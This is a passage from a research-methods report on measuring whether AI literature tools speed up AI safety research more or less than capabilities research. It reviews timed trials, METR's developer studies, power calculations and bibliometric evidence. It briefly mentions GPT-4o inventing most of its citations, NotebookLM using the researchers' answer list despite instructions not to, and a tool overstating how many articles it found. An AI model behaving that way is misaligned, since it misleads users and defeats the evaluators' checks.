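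Finally, the evaluator should use screen recordings or activity logs to track how a random subsample of each group spends a working week. This shows whether either group misremembers how long its literature work takes. The recordings can't show how long the work would have taken without the tool, so someone still has to estimate that. An outside expert could do so by watching the recordings without being told which group each person belongs to. The expert may be wrong, but the same person will be judging both groups.

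METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated how much time seven of METR's technical staff saved on tasks they did with Claude Code in January 2026. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 times to about 13 times, and METR treats them as a rough upper limit on the true uplift. Because results can vary this much among seven people, a few volunteers from each group would not be enough for a comparison.

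Random selection is important because volunteers can be unusual. METR believes that its recent experiments missed the developers who expect the most from AI, because those developers did not want to work without it. Researchers can keep all their tools during a recorded week, so they would have no reason to refuse on those grounds, but some will still object to being watched. If many more capabilities than safety researchers refuse, for example because their employers want to keep their work secret, the evaluator should apply the corrections from the recordings only to the kinds of researcher who agreed to take part.

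## Testing the tools in controlled experiments

When researchers answer a survey about uplift, they have to guess how their work would have gone without the tool. In a controlled experiment, some participants work without the tool, or all of them do some tasks without it, and the evaluator compares the results. These experiments are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to start with a cheaper test that needs researchers only as graders. The evaluator asks the tool questions from both safety and capabilities research and checks whether it answers them equally well.

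### Grading the answers

The evaluation of OpenScholar is a good template for this test. Ai2 and the University of Washington built OpenScholar to write cited answers from 45 million open-access papers, and *Nature* published the evaluation in February 2026. According to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), the team gathered 3,000 queries and 250 long answers by experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. It scored OpenScholar and several rival models automatically, then had 16 scientists compare the models' answers with the experts'.

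The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answer 51% of the time. When the team combined OpenScholar's search and citation steps with GPT-4o, a much bigger model from OpenAI, the scientists preferred the AI answer 70% of the time. Without those steps, they preferred GPT-4o's answer only 32% of the time, so most of the improvement came from better retrieval rather than a better model. GPT-4o alone also made up 78% to 90% of its citations, while OpenScholar cited sources about as accurately as the experts did. The difference in correctness was much smaller. Nature Asia's press release *Computer science* (2026) puts OpenScholar 6.1% ahead of GPT-4o and 5.5% ahead of PaperQA2, another literature tool. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's assistants can search the web before they answer, so its fabrication rate is a poor guide to theirs.

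These figures don't separate safety questions from capabilities questions, which would both count as computer science. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) says that the computer science questions later became ScholarQA-CS2, a test in the larger AstaBench. An evaluator could label those questions with the codebook described earlier, but would probably find few about safety and would have to collect more from researchers in both fields. The test needs about 390 questions from each field to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 55% preference for the tool in one and 45% in the other.

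Each field's questions need graders from that field, and one group may grade more harshly than the other. Asking graders to compare the tool's answer with a human expert's, as in the OpenScholar study, partly solves this because a harsh grader will be harsh on both answers.

### Checking what the tool can find

A tool can write accurately about the papers it finds and still miss most of the relevant ones. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested this on a small literature that Schultz had already reviewed by hand: 102 journal articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. They gave five AI tools the same request. The best found 42 of the articles, the worst found 7, and all five together found 57.

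Much of this was due to access. Two of the tools were coding agents that can use the user's own browser. After Al Kalbani logged in to a university library, one agent's total rose from 42 to 82 and the other's from 15 to 79. Before the login, one agent found none of the 11 articles from the American Meteorological Society, which were free to read, because the society's website blocked its automated requests.

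Paywalls probably matter less in AI, where researchers post much of their work as free preprints. But a tool that searches only a scholarly index will miss the forum posts that many safety researchers rely on.

To compare the two fields, an evaluator could take 50 recent papers from each, give the tool a one-sentence description of each paper's subject, ask for relevant work, and count how many of the paper's citations it returns. The evaluator should count papers, forum posts and company blog posts separately. In an invented example, the average paper in each field cites 40 works, all of them papers except for 10 forum posts cited by the safety paper. If the tool finds 70% of the papers in both fields but none of the posts, its coverage is 70% for capabilities and 53% for safety. The lower coverage would reduce safety researchers' uplift only if they could find the posts more easily without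 the tool. Google Scholar may miss the posts too, and someone who reads the forum every day may not need a tool to find them.

The tool must not be able to copy the answers. Al Kalbani and colleagues had to discard a search by a sixth tool, NotebookLM, because it used their published list of articles despite instructions not to. An evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing papers too new for the tool to have indexed. The evaluator should also ask for a full list of results, since one tool reported 35 relevant articles but named only 16. Authors who used the tool to write their papers will also have cited what it found. This makes the tool's coverage look better in whichever field uses it more.

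### Why good answers are not uplift

OpenScholar's 51% means its answers were about as good as an expert's. It doesn't measure how long an expert would have taken to write the answer, how long a reader needs to check the model's answer, or whether the answer improved anyone's research. Two groups could get equally good answers and still have different uplifts if one spends more time on literature or has more to check.

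Checking AI output can become the slowest part of the work. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026), twelve AI researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper using several AI tools. All three teams reported that the AI produced material faster than they could evaluate it, and one decided to stop using AI to design its experiment. Observers logged 33 uses of AI but could record what the team did with the output in only six cases. No team worked without AI, so the short deadline may explain much of the teams' difficulty keeping up.

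In a pilot for the British foreign ministry, Avis, Ball and colleagues (*AI and Rapid Evidence Reviews*, 2026) similarly found the tools most useful for getting to know a subject and less useful for producing reliable, verifiable information quickly. Al Kalbani and colleagues also had two experts score literature syntheses without knowing which tool had written them. The experts thought the syntheses were largely accurate but contained little insight. Such syntheses may be good enough for an engineer who needs a list of known methods, but less useful to someone working on a conceptual problem in alignment.

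### Timing people with and without the tools

Measuring uplift directly requires timing people. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a timed comparison done in early 2024 for the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation. Two junior researchers with similar experience worked separately, with the same instructions, to review the evidence on how the spread of new technology affects British growth and productivity. One used no AI, and the other used Elicit, Consensus (another literature tool), ChatGPT and Claude.

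| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding studies | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting them | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The review done with AI took 23% less time overall than the one done without it. It had taken 36% less time up to the first draft, but the government departments that commissioned the reviews thought that draft was weaker, and the extra revision used up about a quarter of the hours saved. An experiment that measured time only up to the first draft would have overstated the gain.

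Egan and colleagues judged the finished reviews to be similar in quality. One cited 20 studies and the other 22, but only four appeared in both. The tools may be partly responsible, since Elicit and Google Scholar returned completely different first pages for the same search. But two people working without AI might also have chosen different studies, and the difference in hours may simply reflect one researcher being faster. With only one person in each condition, the experiment can't separate the effects of the tools from differences between the researchers. Egan and colleagues call the exercise a case study and say that its results don't generalise.

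The larger comparisons come from medicine and cover single steps of a review. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had 16 clinicians and researchers select studies and extract data with and without LEADS, a model the team had trained for these tasks. With LEADS, participants worked faster, found 81% of the relevant studies instead of 78%, and extracted data with 85% accuracy instead of 80%.

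Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, ran a randomised trial in which five reviewers summarised and assessed papers on mpox. They completed 20 tasks, nine of them with a summary by an OpenAI model. The tasks with a summary took about 7.9 minutes less, but the margin of error runs from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster. Accuracy was 100% in both conditions, so the grading could not have detected an improvement in quality. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* reports an even smaller test, with two participants.

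| Comparison | People | Work | Time saved | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and colleagues | 2 | Whole review | 23% | 1.30 |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | Selecting studies | 20.8% | 1.26 |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | Extracting data | 26.9% | 1.37 |
| Ishikane and colleagues | 5 | Summarising and assessing papers | 23% | 1.30 |
| *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis* | 2 | Selecting studies | 44.2% | 1.79 |

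Most of these speedups are close to 1.3, far below the factor of nearly 20 that the Oxford and Imperial academics thought possible. A speedup of 1.3 would add only a few per cent to a researcher's output, as in the earlier example where the tool halved searching time but not reading time. Today's tools are better than the ones in these tests and may well save more time. But none of the tests included AI safety or capabilities researchers, so we can't tell from them whether the speedup differs between the two fields.

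Tools also change faster than anyone can run a trial. Slides from the National Academies describe a possible solution for testing tools used to update Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence. One long-running study would compare several AI tools with the same conventional method, drop those that perform badly and add new ones as they appear. A study of AI researchers could use the same structure.

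The most relevant large experiment on researchers may be the one behind Anthropic's survey of social scientists, in which some of them are randomly given access to Claude Code. Anthropic said in May 2026 that the experiment was still running, with results to come later. It plans to examine the content of the researchers' work as well as the quantity. Because the experiment tests a coding agent on social scientists, it will provide little evidence about literature tools, but it could show whether access to AI changes what researchers finish over several months.

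### METR's trials with software developers

The most informative experiments on AI and skilled technical work so far are METR's trials with software developers. The first, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

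Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. Screen recordings showed that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for the AI and review its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

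The result applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their projects extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising it. But the error in the developers' estimates is a strong reason to time people instead of asking them. The developers had a good sense of which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about whether AI would speed up or slow down their work.

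Those forecasts also made the trial more accurate. By chance, the tasks done with AI were slightly harder, and a simple comparison of average times would have shown a slowdown of 34%. Adjusting for the forecasts reduced the estimate to 19%. A similar imbalance in only one field could create a false difference between safety and capabilities researchers.

METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks with AI took 18% less time among returning developers and 4% less among new ones, but both margins of error include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low because some developers refused to work without AI or held tasks back. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned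 to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses METR's data to gauge how much this could matter. The average time saving was 6% across the whole sample. It was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, 5% on the rest, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these had the largest gains, which raised the estimate to 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect, and nobody knows how much time AI would have saved on the missing tasks.

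### How refusals would distort a comparison

Refusals could bias the ratio of the safety estimate to the capabilities estimate if they are more common in one field. If they were equally common in both and affected the same kinds of task, both estimates would be too low by about the same proportion, and the ratio might still be accurate.

Suppose that in both fields the tool makes half of all literature tasks twice as fast and the other half 1.2 times as fast. The average speedup, using the geometric mean, is 1.55. Now suppose that capabilities researchers keep half of their high-gain tasks out of the trial, while safety researchers submit everything. High-gain tasks then make up only a third of the capabilities sample, and its average speedup falls to 1.42. The speedup for safety researchers appears 9% larger, even though the tool helps both fields equally. A larger sample would narrow the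 margin of error but would not remove this bias.

The error could go in either direction. People at companies that build AI may be the least willing to work without it, and some of them do safety research. The evaluator should therefore record how many people in each field decline and why. The evaluator should also ask participants to describe the tasks they hold back and forecast how much time the tool would have saved. TFD's result suggests that such forecasts give some information about which tasks gain most.

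The choice of control condition also affects how many people refuse. Giving up all AI for half of one's work is a lot to ask. It is much easier to give up one literature tool while keeping coding agents and ordinary chatbots, and this comparison also measures what a funder of that tool would want to know. A trial of research-synthesis tools in general would require participants to give up the deep research modes of chatbots too, and more of them would probably object.

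### A trial for both fields

The trial should compare safety researchers and capabilities researchers who are at similar career stages and have similar experience with the tool. Everyone should get the same short training, because otherwise the field that adopted the tool earlier will seem to benefit more.

The hardest decision is which tasks to use. Fixed tasks, which the evaluator writes in advance, prevent people from holding back the ones where the tool would help most. METR is considering them for that reason. The evaluator can also pair each safety task with a similar capabilities task. The safety task might be to find published methods for detecting a hidden objective in a model, and the capabilities task might be to find published methods for reducing the memory that training requires. The two should take about the same time without the tool and have a similar number of relevant papers.

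But matching can remove a real difference. If safety questions are vaguer, or depend more on forum posts, a trial that uses only equally clear questions with equally well-indexed answers will miss one of the main reasons the tool might help safety researchers less. The main estimate should therefore come from tasks typical of each field's work, for example a random sample of those researchers listed in the earlier questionnaire. The matched pairs can then help explain any difference. If the tool is equally useful on the matched tasks but less useful on typical safety tasks, the cause is the questions or the literature rather than the researchers.

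Participants should describe each task and forecast how long it will take with and without the tool, before they know which way they will do it. Experimenters should then randomly assign each task to be done with or without the tool. They should randomise separately within each field, and preferably for each person, so that everyone does about half of their tasks with the tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment on AI feedback that also randomised within fields, covering 34,340 new preprints across 150 fields.

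Software should record the time. In the trial by Ishikane and colleagues, a web application revealed the condition just before each task and timed the task from the start of data entry until the reviewer submitted the form. A literature trial should also record when people are actively working, since a deep research report may take half an hour to arrive while its user does something else. The recorded time should include checking and any revisions that graders ask for.

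Graders should not know whether a participant used the tool. They may recognise AI prose, so participants should submit their results in a standard form, such as a list of papers with one sentence on each and a short conclusion. Graders should check whether the claims match the cited papers and whether anything important is missing. The scale must leave room for improvement, which it doesn't if everybody scores 100%.

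The analysis can use an equation like this one:

log(time) = researcher's usual speed + a × log(forecast time without the tool) + b × tool + c × tool × safety

Here "tool" is 1 for tasks with the tool and 0 for the others, and "safety" is 1 for safety researchers. The tool multiplies the time of a capabilities task by e<sup>b</sup> and that of a safety task by e<sup>b+c</sup>. The speedup for safety divided by the speedup for capabilities is therefore e<sup>−c</sup>, and a value above 1 means safety work speeds up more. The analysis should count every task in its randomly assigned condition, even if the participant broke the rules or didn't use the tool. Leaving out tasks where people ignored the tool would make it look more useful than it is.

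### How many tasks the trial needs

A trial needs far more data to compare a tool's effects on safety and capabilities research than to measure its overall effect. If half of the tasks come from each field, each field's estimate uses half the sample, so its standard error is 1.41 times that of the overall estimate. Subtracting one field's estimate from the other's multiplies the error by 1.41 again. The difference between the fields therefore has twice the standard error of the overall effect, and measuring it equally precisely takes four times as many tasks.

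The number of tasks also depends on how much their times vary. Let σ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of task time, and r the ratio of the two speedups that the trial should be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% significance test, the total number of independent tasks is:

N = (2.8 × 4σ / ln r)<sup>2</sup>

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% test, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. A reasonable assumption for σ is 0.8, which means about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as the typical one. METR's first trial was somewhat less noisy, with a margin of error that implies a σ of about 0.6 after allowing for the developers' forecasts.

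| Ratio to detect | Tasks if σ = 0.8 | Tasks if σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 8,800 | 5,000 |
| 1.25 | 1,600 | 900 |

To detect a 10% difference, a trial would need about eleven times as many tasks as METR's second study. If METR's first trial had been split evenly between two fields, it could have reliably detected only differences larger than about 55%.

Half of these tasks have to come from safety researchers, and there may not be enough researchers to complete them. The developers in METR's study completed about 15 tasks each. At that rate, detecting a 10% difference requires about 295 safety researchers, almost 30% of the invented 1,000-person field used earlier. Detecting a 25% difference requires 54. The numbers rise if the tool helps some people much more than others, because each additional task from the same person then adds less information. If the tool's effect varies between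 people with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, the trial needs about 365 safety researchers to detect a 10% difference and 66 to detect a 25% difference.

Even 54 participants could be hard to recruit. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed about its 2026 survey responded, and taking part in a trial is much more work. At that rate, inviting all 1,000 safety researchers would bring in 20 participants and about 300 tasks. Adding more capabilities researchers can partly make up for a shortage of safety tasks. For example, 600 safety tasks and 1,230 capabilities tasks give the same statistical power as about 800 of each. But with fewer than about 400 safety tasks, no number of capabilities tasks would be enough to detect a 25% difference.

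Payment might attract more participants. If tasks took two hours each, as METR's did on average, and participants earned $150 an hour, pay would total $480,000 for 1,600 tasks and $2.6 million for 8,800. Paying $50 an hour would be cheaper, but METR's second study shows the risk of doing so.

The smaller trial may be good enough, because these ratios compare speeds on literature tasks, which are only part of a researcher's job. Suppose that both groups spend 25% of their time on literature, and that the tool makes this work 2 times as fast in safety and 1.6 times as fast in capabilities. The speeds differ by 25%, but the uplifts are 1.14 and 1.10, so the differential uplift is only 1.04. A 10% difference in speed would change the differential uplift by less than 2%, so an evaluator would learn more by spending the money on better estimates of adoption and time use.

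### Other ways to randomise

In the crossover trial above, each researcher works both with and without the tool, so differences in how fast people work don't add noise to the comparison. If each researcher worked in only one condition, detecting a 25% difference would take about 255 researchers in each field instead of 54, assuming a standard deviation of 0.4 in people's log speed. METR also points out that assigning each person to one condition makes selection worse among developers, though it removes the incentive to hold back particular tasks.

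A crossover works only if one task doesn't affect the next. Someone who has used the tool to map a subject will find the next question on that subject easier even without it, which makes the tool look less useful. The tasks should therefore be on separate subjects and short enough to finish in one sitting. With tasks this short, a crossover trial provides little evidence about whether people do better research over a year.

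To measure longer-term effects, a company could stagger access to a new tool, choosing at random which safety and capabilities teams get it first. The evaluator then compares teams that have the tool with similar teams that are still waiting. Few people would refuse to take part, because every team eventually gets the tool. The main weakness is the small number of teams. If a company has four safety teams, one that happens to finish a big project during the comparison could determine the result. Staggering also can't be used for a tool that is already public, unless the company adds something new to it.

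In an encouragement design, the evaluator offers a random half of the researchers a free subscription and some training, but everyone can still use whatever tools they like. This avoids almost all refusals and suits public tools. Anthropic's experiment with social scientists may work in a similar way, if those who don't receive access can still buy their own. But the offer changes only some people's behaviour. If it raises regular use from 40% to 60%, the measured effect is only a fifth of the tool's effect on those who use it because of the offer, and the trial needs 25 times as many observations, or 40,000 tasks instead of 1,600.

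Paying researchers to do 40,000 timed tasks would cost too much, so an encouragement trial needs an outcome that is cheap to collect. The experiment on AI feedback could include tens of thousands of preprints because it measured whether and how authors revised them, and those revisions are public. A similar trial with safety and capabilities researchers could count the papers they post and the works those papers cite, although these counts measure research progress less directly than task times do.

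## Reading the effect from papers, citations and code

Papers, reference lists and code repositories already record what researchers produce, so an evaluator can look for uplift in them without recruiting anyone. A tool that makes researchers more productive might lead them to post more papers a year, leave less time between papers or cite a wider range of work. These records began before the tools existed and cover thousands of people. But they don't show why output changed, and much besides literature tools has changed in AI research since 2022.

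### Papers per author

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) uses 2.1 million preprints (papers that authors post online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science. The rest came from bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

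To identify authors who used a language model, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. They used the differences to flag later abstracts that a model had probably helped write. They counted each author as an adopter from the month of that author's first flagged paper.

They then followed 168,553 authors from January 2022 to mid-2024 and compared the change in each adopter's monthly output with the change over the same period among similar authors who had not adopted. This method is called difference-in-differences. Relative to non-adopters, adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN.

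Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that language models caused these increases. The detector can only flag someone who posts a paper, so authors are more likely to be counted as adopters during a productive spell. Adopters may also have differed from other authors before they adopted. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers 1,121,912 papers, reports more AI-modified text in papers by first authors who post preprints often. Comparing authors with their own past removes constant differences in productivity, but not the effect of output that was already rising.

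The other big study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. A language model trained to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75%, that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't, received 4.84 times more citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. The advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

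AI papers also covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how far a batch of papers spread from its centre. The spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many people work on the same popular problem without building on one another's results.

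In this study, "using AI" means using it as a research method. The most common methods include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which sort data or images and have nothing to do with reading papers. We therefore can't use the factor of three to estimate the effect of a literature tool.

We can't use either study's productivity results to learn about safety or capabilities research, because both leave out AI research. Hao and colleagues excluded all of computer science and mathematics. Kusumegi and colleagues excluded the core AI subfields to avoid mistaking the boom in AI research for an effect of language models.

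To compare the two fields with Kusumegi and colleagues' method, an evaluator would have to restore the excluded AI papers, use papers posted before 2023 to label each author as a safety or capabilities researcher, and estimate the effect for each group. The boom would still be a problem if it lifted one field more than the other. Kusumegi and colleagues also analysed the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, along with 28,000 referee reports. They used these to study quality, but an evaluator could use a codebook to sort the same papers into safety and capabilities, then compare the scores of AI-assisted papers in each field.

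Hao and colleagues' method needs a bigger change, because their classifier flags papers that use AI as a method, and nearly every paper in AI research does. An evaluator would need another sign that the researchers had used a literature tool. The method's measure of spread would work as it is, provided the batches of safety and capabilities papers were the same size, because a bigger batch contains more outliers.

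### Help with writing and help with reading

A more basic weakness of text detection is that it picks up help with writing rather than use of literature tools. It misses a researcher who finds every source through Elicit and then writes the paper alone, and it counts as an adopter someone who has never used a literature tool but asks ChatGPT to polish an abstract.

Suppose that half of all authors use a literature tool, and that 60% of those users and 40% of everyone else also get AI help with writing (these figures are invented). Even if the detector made no mistakes, 60% of the flagged group and 40% of the unflagged group would use a literature tool. If the tool raises a user's output by 10%, it would raise the flagged group's output by about 6% and the unflagged group's by about 4%, a difference of only 2 percentage points. Any effect of the writing help would add to that difference, and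 could easily be larger.

The gains that Kusumegi and colleagues found are consistent with models helping people write. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89.3% for adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions, but by 40.0% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. People who write in a second language have more to gain from a model that writes fluent English. This alone could make output grow at different rates in safety and capabilities research. The arXiv figures for the same two groups are 37.7% and 23.7%. If the first group made up half of capabilities authors and a fifth of safety authors (invented shares), and everyone else gained 23.7%, capabilities output would rise by 30.7% and safety output by 26.5%. Safety would appear to be falling 3% behind only because the two fields have different mixes of authors.

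Detectors also work better on some groups than on others. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) uses words that suddenly became common after ChatGPT's release to estimate a lower bound on the share of abstracts that a model has processed. The bound varies between groups of papers, but Kobak and colleagues warn that this may reflect how well people disguise their use of models rather than how many people use them. They think the true share may be closer to the highest bounds, around 30% at the time.

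The words that suggest AI-written text also change over time. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 words through 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. It found that 796 words surged after 2022, 199 declined, and 71 rose and then dropped. One of these 71 was "delve", which was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. The shifts were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics. A detector that relied on "delve" would have registered its fall in 2025 as a drop in researchers' use of AI. Safety researchers may know these habits of language models unusually well, so they could also be quicker to edit them out.

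Reference lists reflect more directly what researchers read. Kusumegi and colleagues linked their preprints to 101.6 million citations and found that, after adopting language models, authors cited 11.9% more books and the median age of their references fell by 0.379 years. The works they cited were also slightly less well known, with 2.34% lower citation impact. These results show no sign that language models send everyone to the same famous papers, as some people had feared. They don't contradict Hao and colleagues, who found a narrowing in the subjects of papers that use AI as a method.

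People can cite papers they haven't read, and a model can add references while it drafts the text. Kusumegi and colleagues counted only references they could confirm as real. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), the researchers are studying invented references separately.

The most useful part of the *Science* paper for our question is its study of what people opened on arXiv. Kusumegi and colleagues had records of 246 million views and downloads, each with a user code and the referring website. Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing in February 2023, so they compared how reading changed among visitors from Bing and visitors from Google. Bing's visitors began to open books at a 26.3% higher rate, and the papers they opened were 0.18 years younger at the median and had fewer citations.

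This design doesn't depend on anyone's prose style, and Bing's users all got the chatbot at once, however productive they were. Someone with access to the records could label the papers people opened as safety or capabilities and see whether reading shifted more in one field. That wouldn't show whether anyone did better research as a result, and Bing Chat was a much weaker tool than today's deep research agents.

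### A study around a tool's release

The same approach can compare safety and capabilities authors before and after a literature tool comes out. The evaluator labels authors from papers they posted before the release, so that the tool can't affect who is in which group, and follows the same people for a few years on either side. Here is an invented result:

| | Safety authors | Capabilities authors |
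|---|---|---|
| Papers a year before the release | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Papers a year after the release | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Extra papers a year | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Proportional increase | 30% | 20% |
| Average months between papers | 12 → 9.2 | 8 → 6.7 |

Each group gained 0.3 papers a year, so an ordinary difference-in-differences, which subtracts one gain from the other, gives zero. Safety output grew more in proportion, by a factor of 1.3 against 1.2 for capabilities, a ratio of 1.08. The time between papers also fell more for safety, by 2.8 months against 1.3 for capabilities. Differential uplift compares proportional gains, so the evaluator should commit to that comparison before seeing the data.

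Taking logarithms of each author's count would turn ratios into differences, but many authors post nothing in a given year and zero has no logarithm. Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, avoids this by modelling the expected number of papers:

expected papers = exp(author's usual rate + b × after + c × after × safety)

"After" is 1 for years after the release and 0 before, and "safety" is 1 for safety authors. In the example, e<sup>b</sup> is 1.2 and e<sup>c</sup> is 1.08.

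The figure of 1.08 measures the tool's effect only if the two fields would have grown in proportion without it, which the evaluator can partly check by looking at earlier years. Bekkerman and colleagues show how easily a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. In computer science, the average reference list grew from 682 to 1,261 words between 2015 and 2025, and the share of papers with a related-work section rose from 32% to 66%. Both trends began years before 2021, and growth in the number of references per paper seems to have levelled off recently, but someone who compared only 2021 and 2025 might credit language models with both increases.

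A better comparison is between users and non-users in the same field. Suppose everyone in the table used the tool, while similar non-users went from 1.0 to 1.24 papers a year in safety and from 1.5 to 1.62 in capabilities. The tool's effect is then 1.30/1.24 = 1.05 for safety and 1.20/1.08 = 1.11 for capabilities, so the differential uplift is 0.94. The tool would have sped up capabilities research more, even though safety output grew faster.

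Researchers who don't use AI are getting harder to find. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) reports in its title that they are already a minority in biomedicine, at least for writing, and AI use is probably even more common among AI researchers. The few who still avoid AI may be too unusual to serve as a control group.

One way to avoid this problem is to compare topics instead of people. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold should matter most for proteins whose structure was unknown, and basic research on those rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins whose structure was already known. Hill and Stein didn't need to know which scientists had used AlphaFold. For a literature tool, the evaluator could score each topic by how much of its literature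 the tool's index covers. If, after the tool's release, output rises more on well-covered topics than on poorly covered ones, and rises by different amounts in safety and capabilities, the tool is a plausible cause.

The release date is a problem for either design. AlphaFold's predictions had no close rival, but Elicit, ChatGPT, Asta and the deep research modes came out within a few years of one another and have kept changing since. It can also take a year for a better literature search to lead to a paper, and by then another tool has come out.

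There may also be too few safety papers to measure the effect precisely. Suppose 1,000 safety authors post 1,000 papers in the year before the release and 1,300 in the year after. Even with 20,000 capabilities authors in the comparison, chance alone gives the estimate of 1.08 a margin of error of about 8%, so it is barely distinguishable from no difference. Co-authorship makes the real margin wider. In the earlier two-group example, safety researchers as a group gained 1.4% more than capabilities researchers, and detecting that difference would require about 36 times as many safety authors.

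### What else changes the counts

More people and money can raise a field's output without any help from a tool. Dividing output by the number of authors removes some of this effect but introduces another error. If 1,000 established safety authors go from 1.0 to 1.3 papers a year while 1,000 newcomers join and average 0.6, the field's average falls to 0.95. Tracking the same authors throughout avoids this error, but it doesn't remove the effect of a grant that pays for assistants or computing time.

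Growing teams raise the number of papers per author even if nobody does more work. If 100 researchers write 50 papers a year in teams of four, each is an author on two papers. In teams of six, each is an author on three. Splitting the credit for each paper equally among its authors gives each researcher half a paper in both cases. Bekkerman and colleagues found that teams had been growing in all five disciplines they studied, and that growth sped up after 2022 for computer science papers from Asia.

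No way of counting papers, citations or code can capture unpublished company research. A tool could make a company's pre-training staff 20% faster without adding any public papers. If companies also publish less over time to protect their lead, capabilities output would seem to shrink even as it grew. This bias probably makes the tool look more favourable to safety than it is.

Forum posts have a less predictable effect. A count of papers misses safety writing that appears only in posts, and the share it misses may change when AI makes it quick to turn a post into a paper. Suppose a researcher writes ten posts a year and used to turn one into a paper, but now turns two into papers. The number of papers has doubled, but the amount of research is the same. An evaluator should count both posts and papers, treating a post and the paper based on it as one piece of work.

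Citations could help separate good papers from bad ones, but they take years to build up. Kusumegi and colleagues faced a similar delay when they measured quality by whether a preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024. A preprint from January 2023 had 17 months to get there and one from May 2024 had one month, so they adjusted for the month of posting. The evaluator should count citations over the same period after each paper's publication, such as two years, and compare each paper with others in its own field, because papers in a fast-growing field get more citations.

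Paper counts also give a thin paper the same weight as a major result. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, relays arXiv's complaints about thin papers and "salami" papers, which are slices of one study submitted separately. Good prose no longer helps to distinguish major results from thin papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex writing were more likely to pass peer review if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. If one field splits each study into more papers than the other does, it will seem to have the larger uplift.

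### arXiv's cap on submissions

arXiv's response to the flood makes the counts harder still to compare over time. Since 1 October 2026, each person can submit only two papers per calendar month, and rejected papers count towards the two. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced the rule for arXiv and called it a stopgap. Monthly submissions had gone from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In arXiv's AI category, according to Avasthi (2026), they had grown more than sixfold in the last two years.

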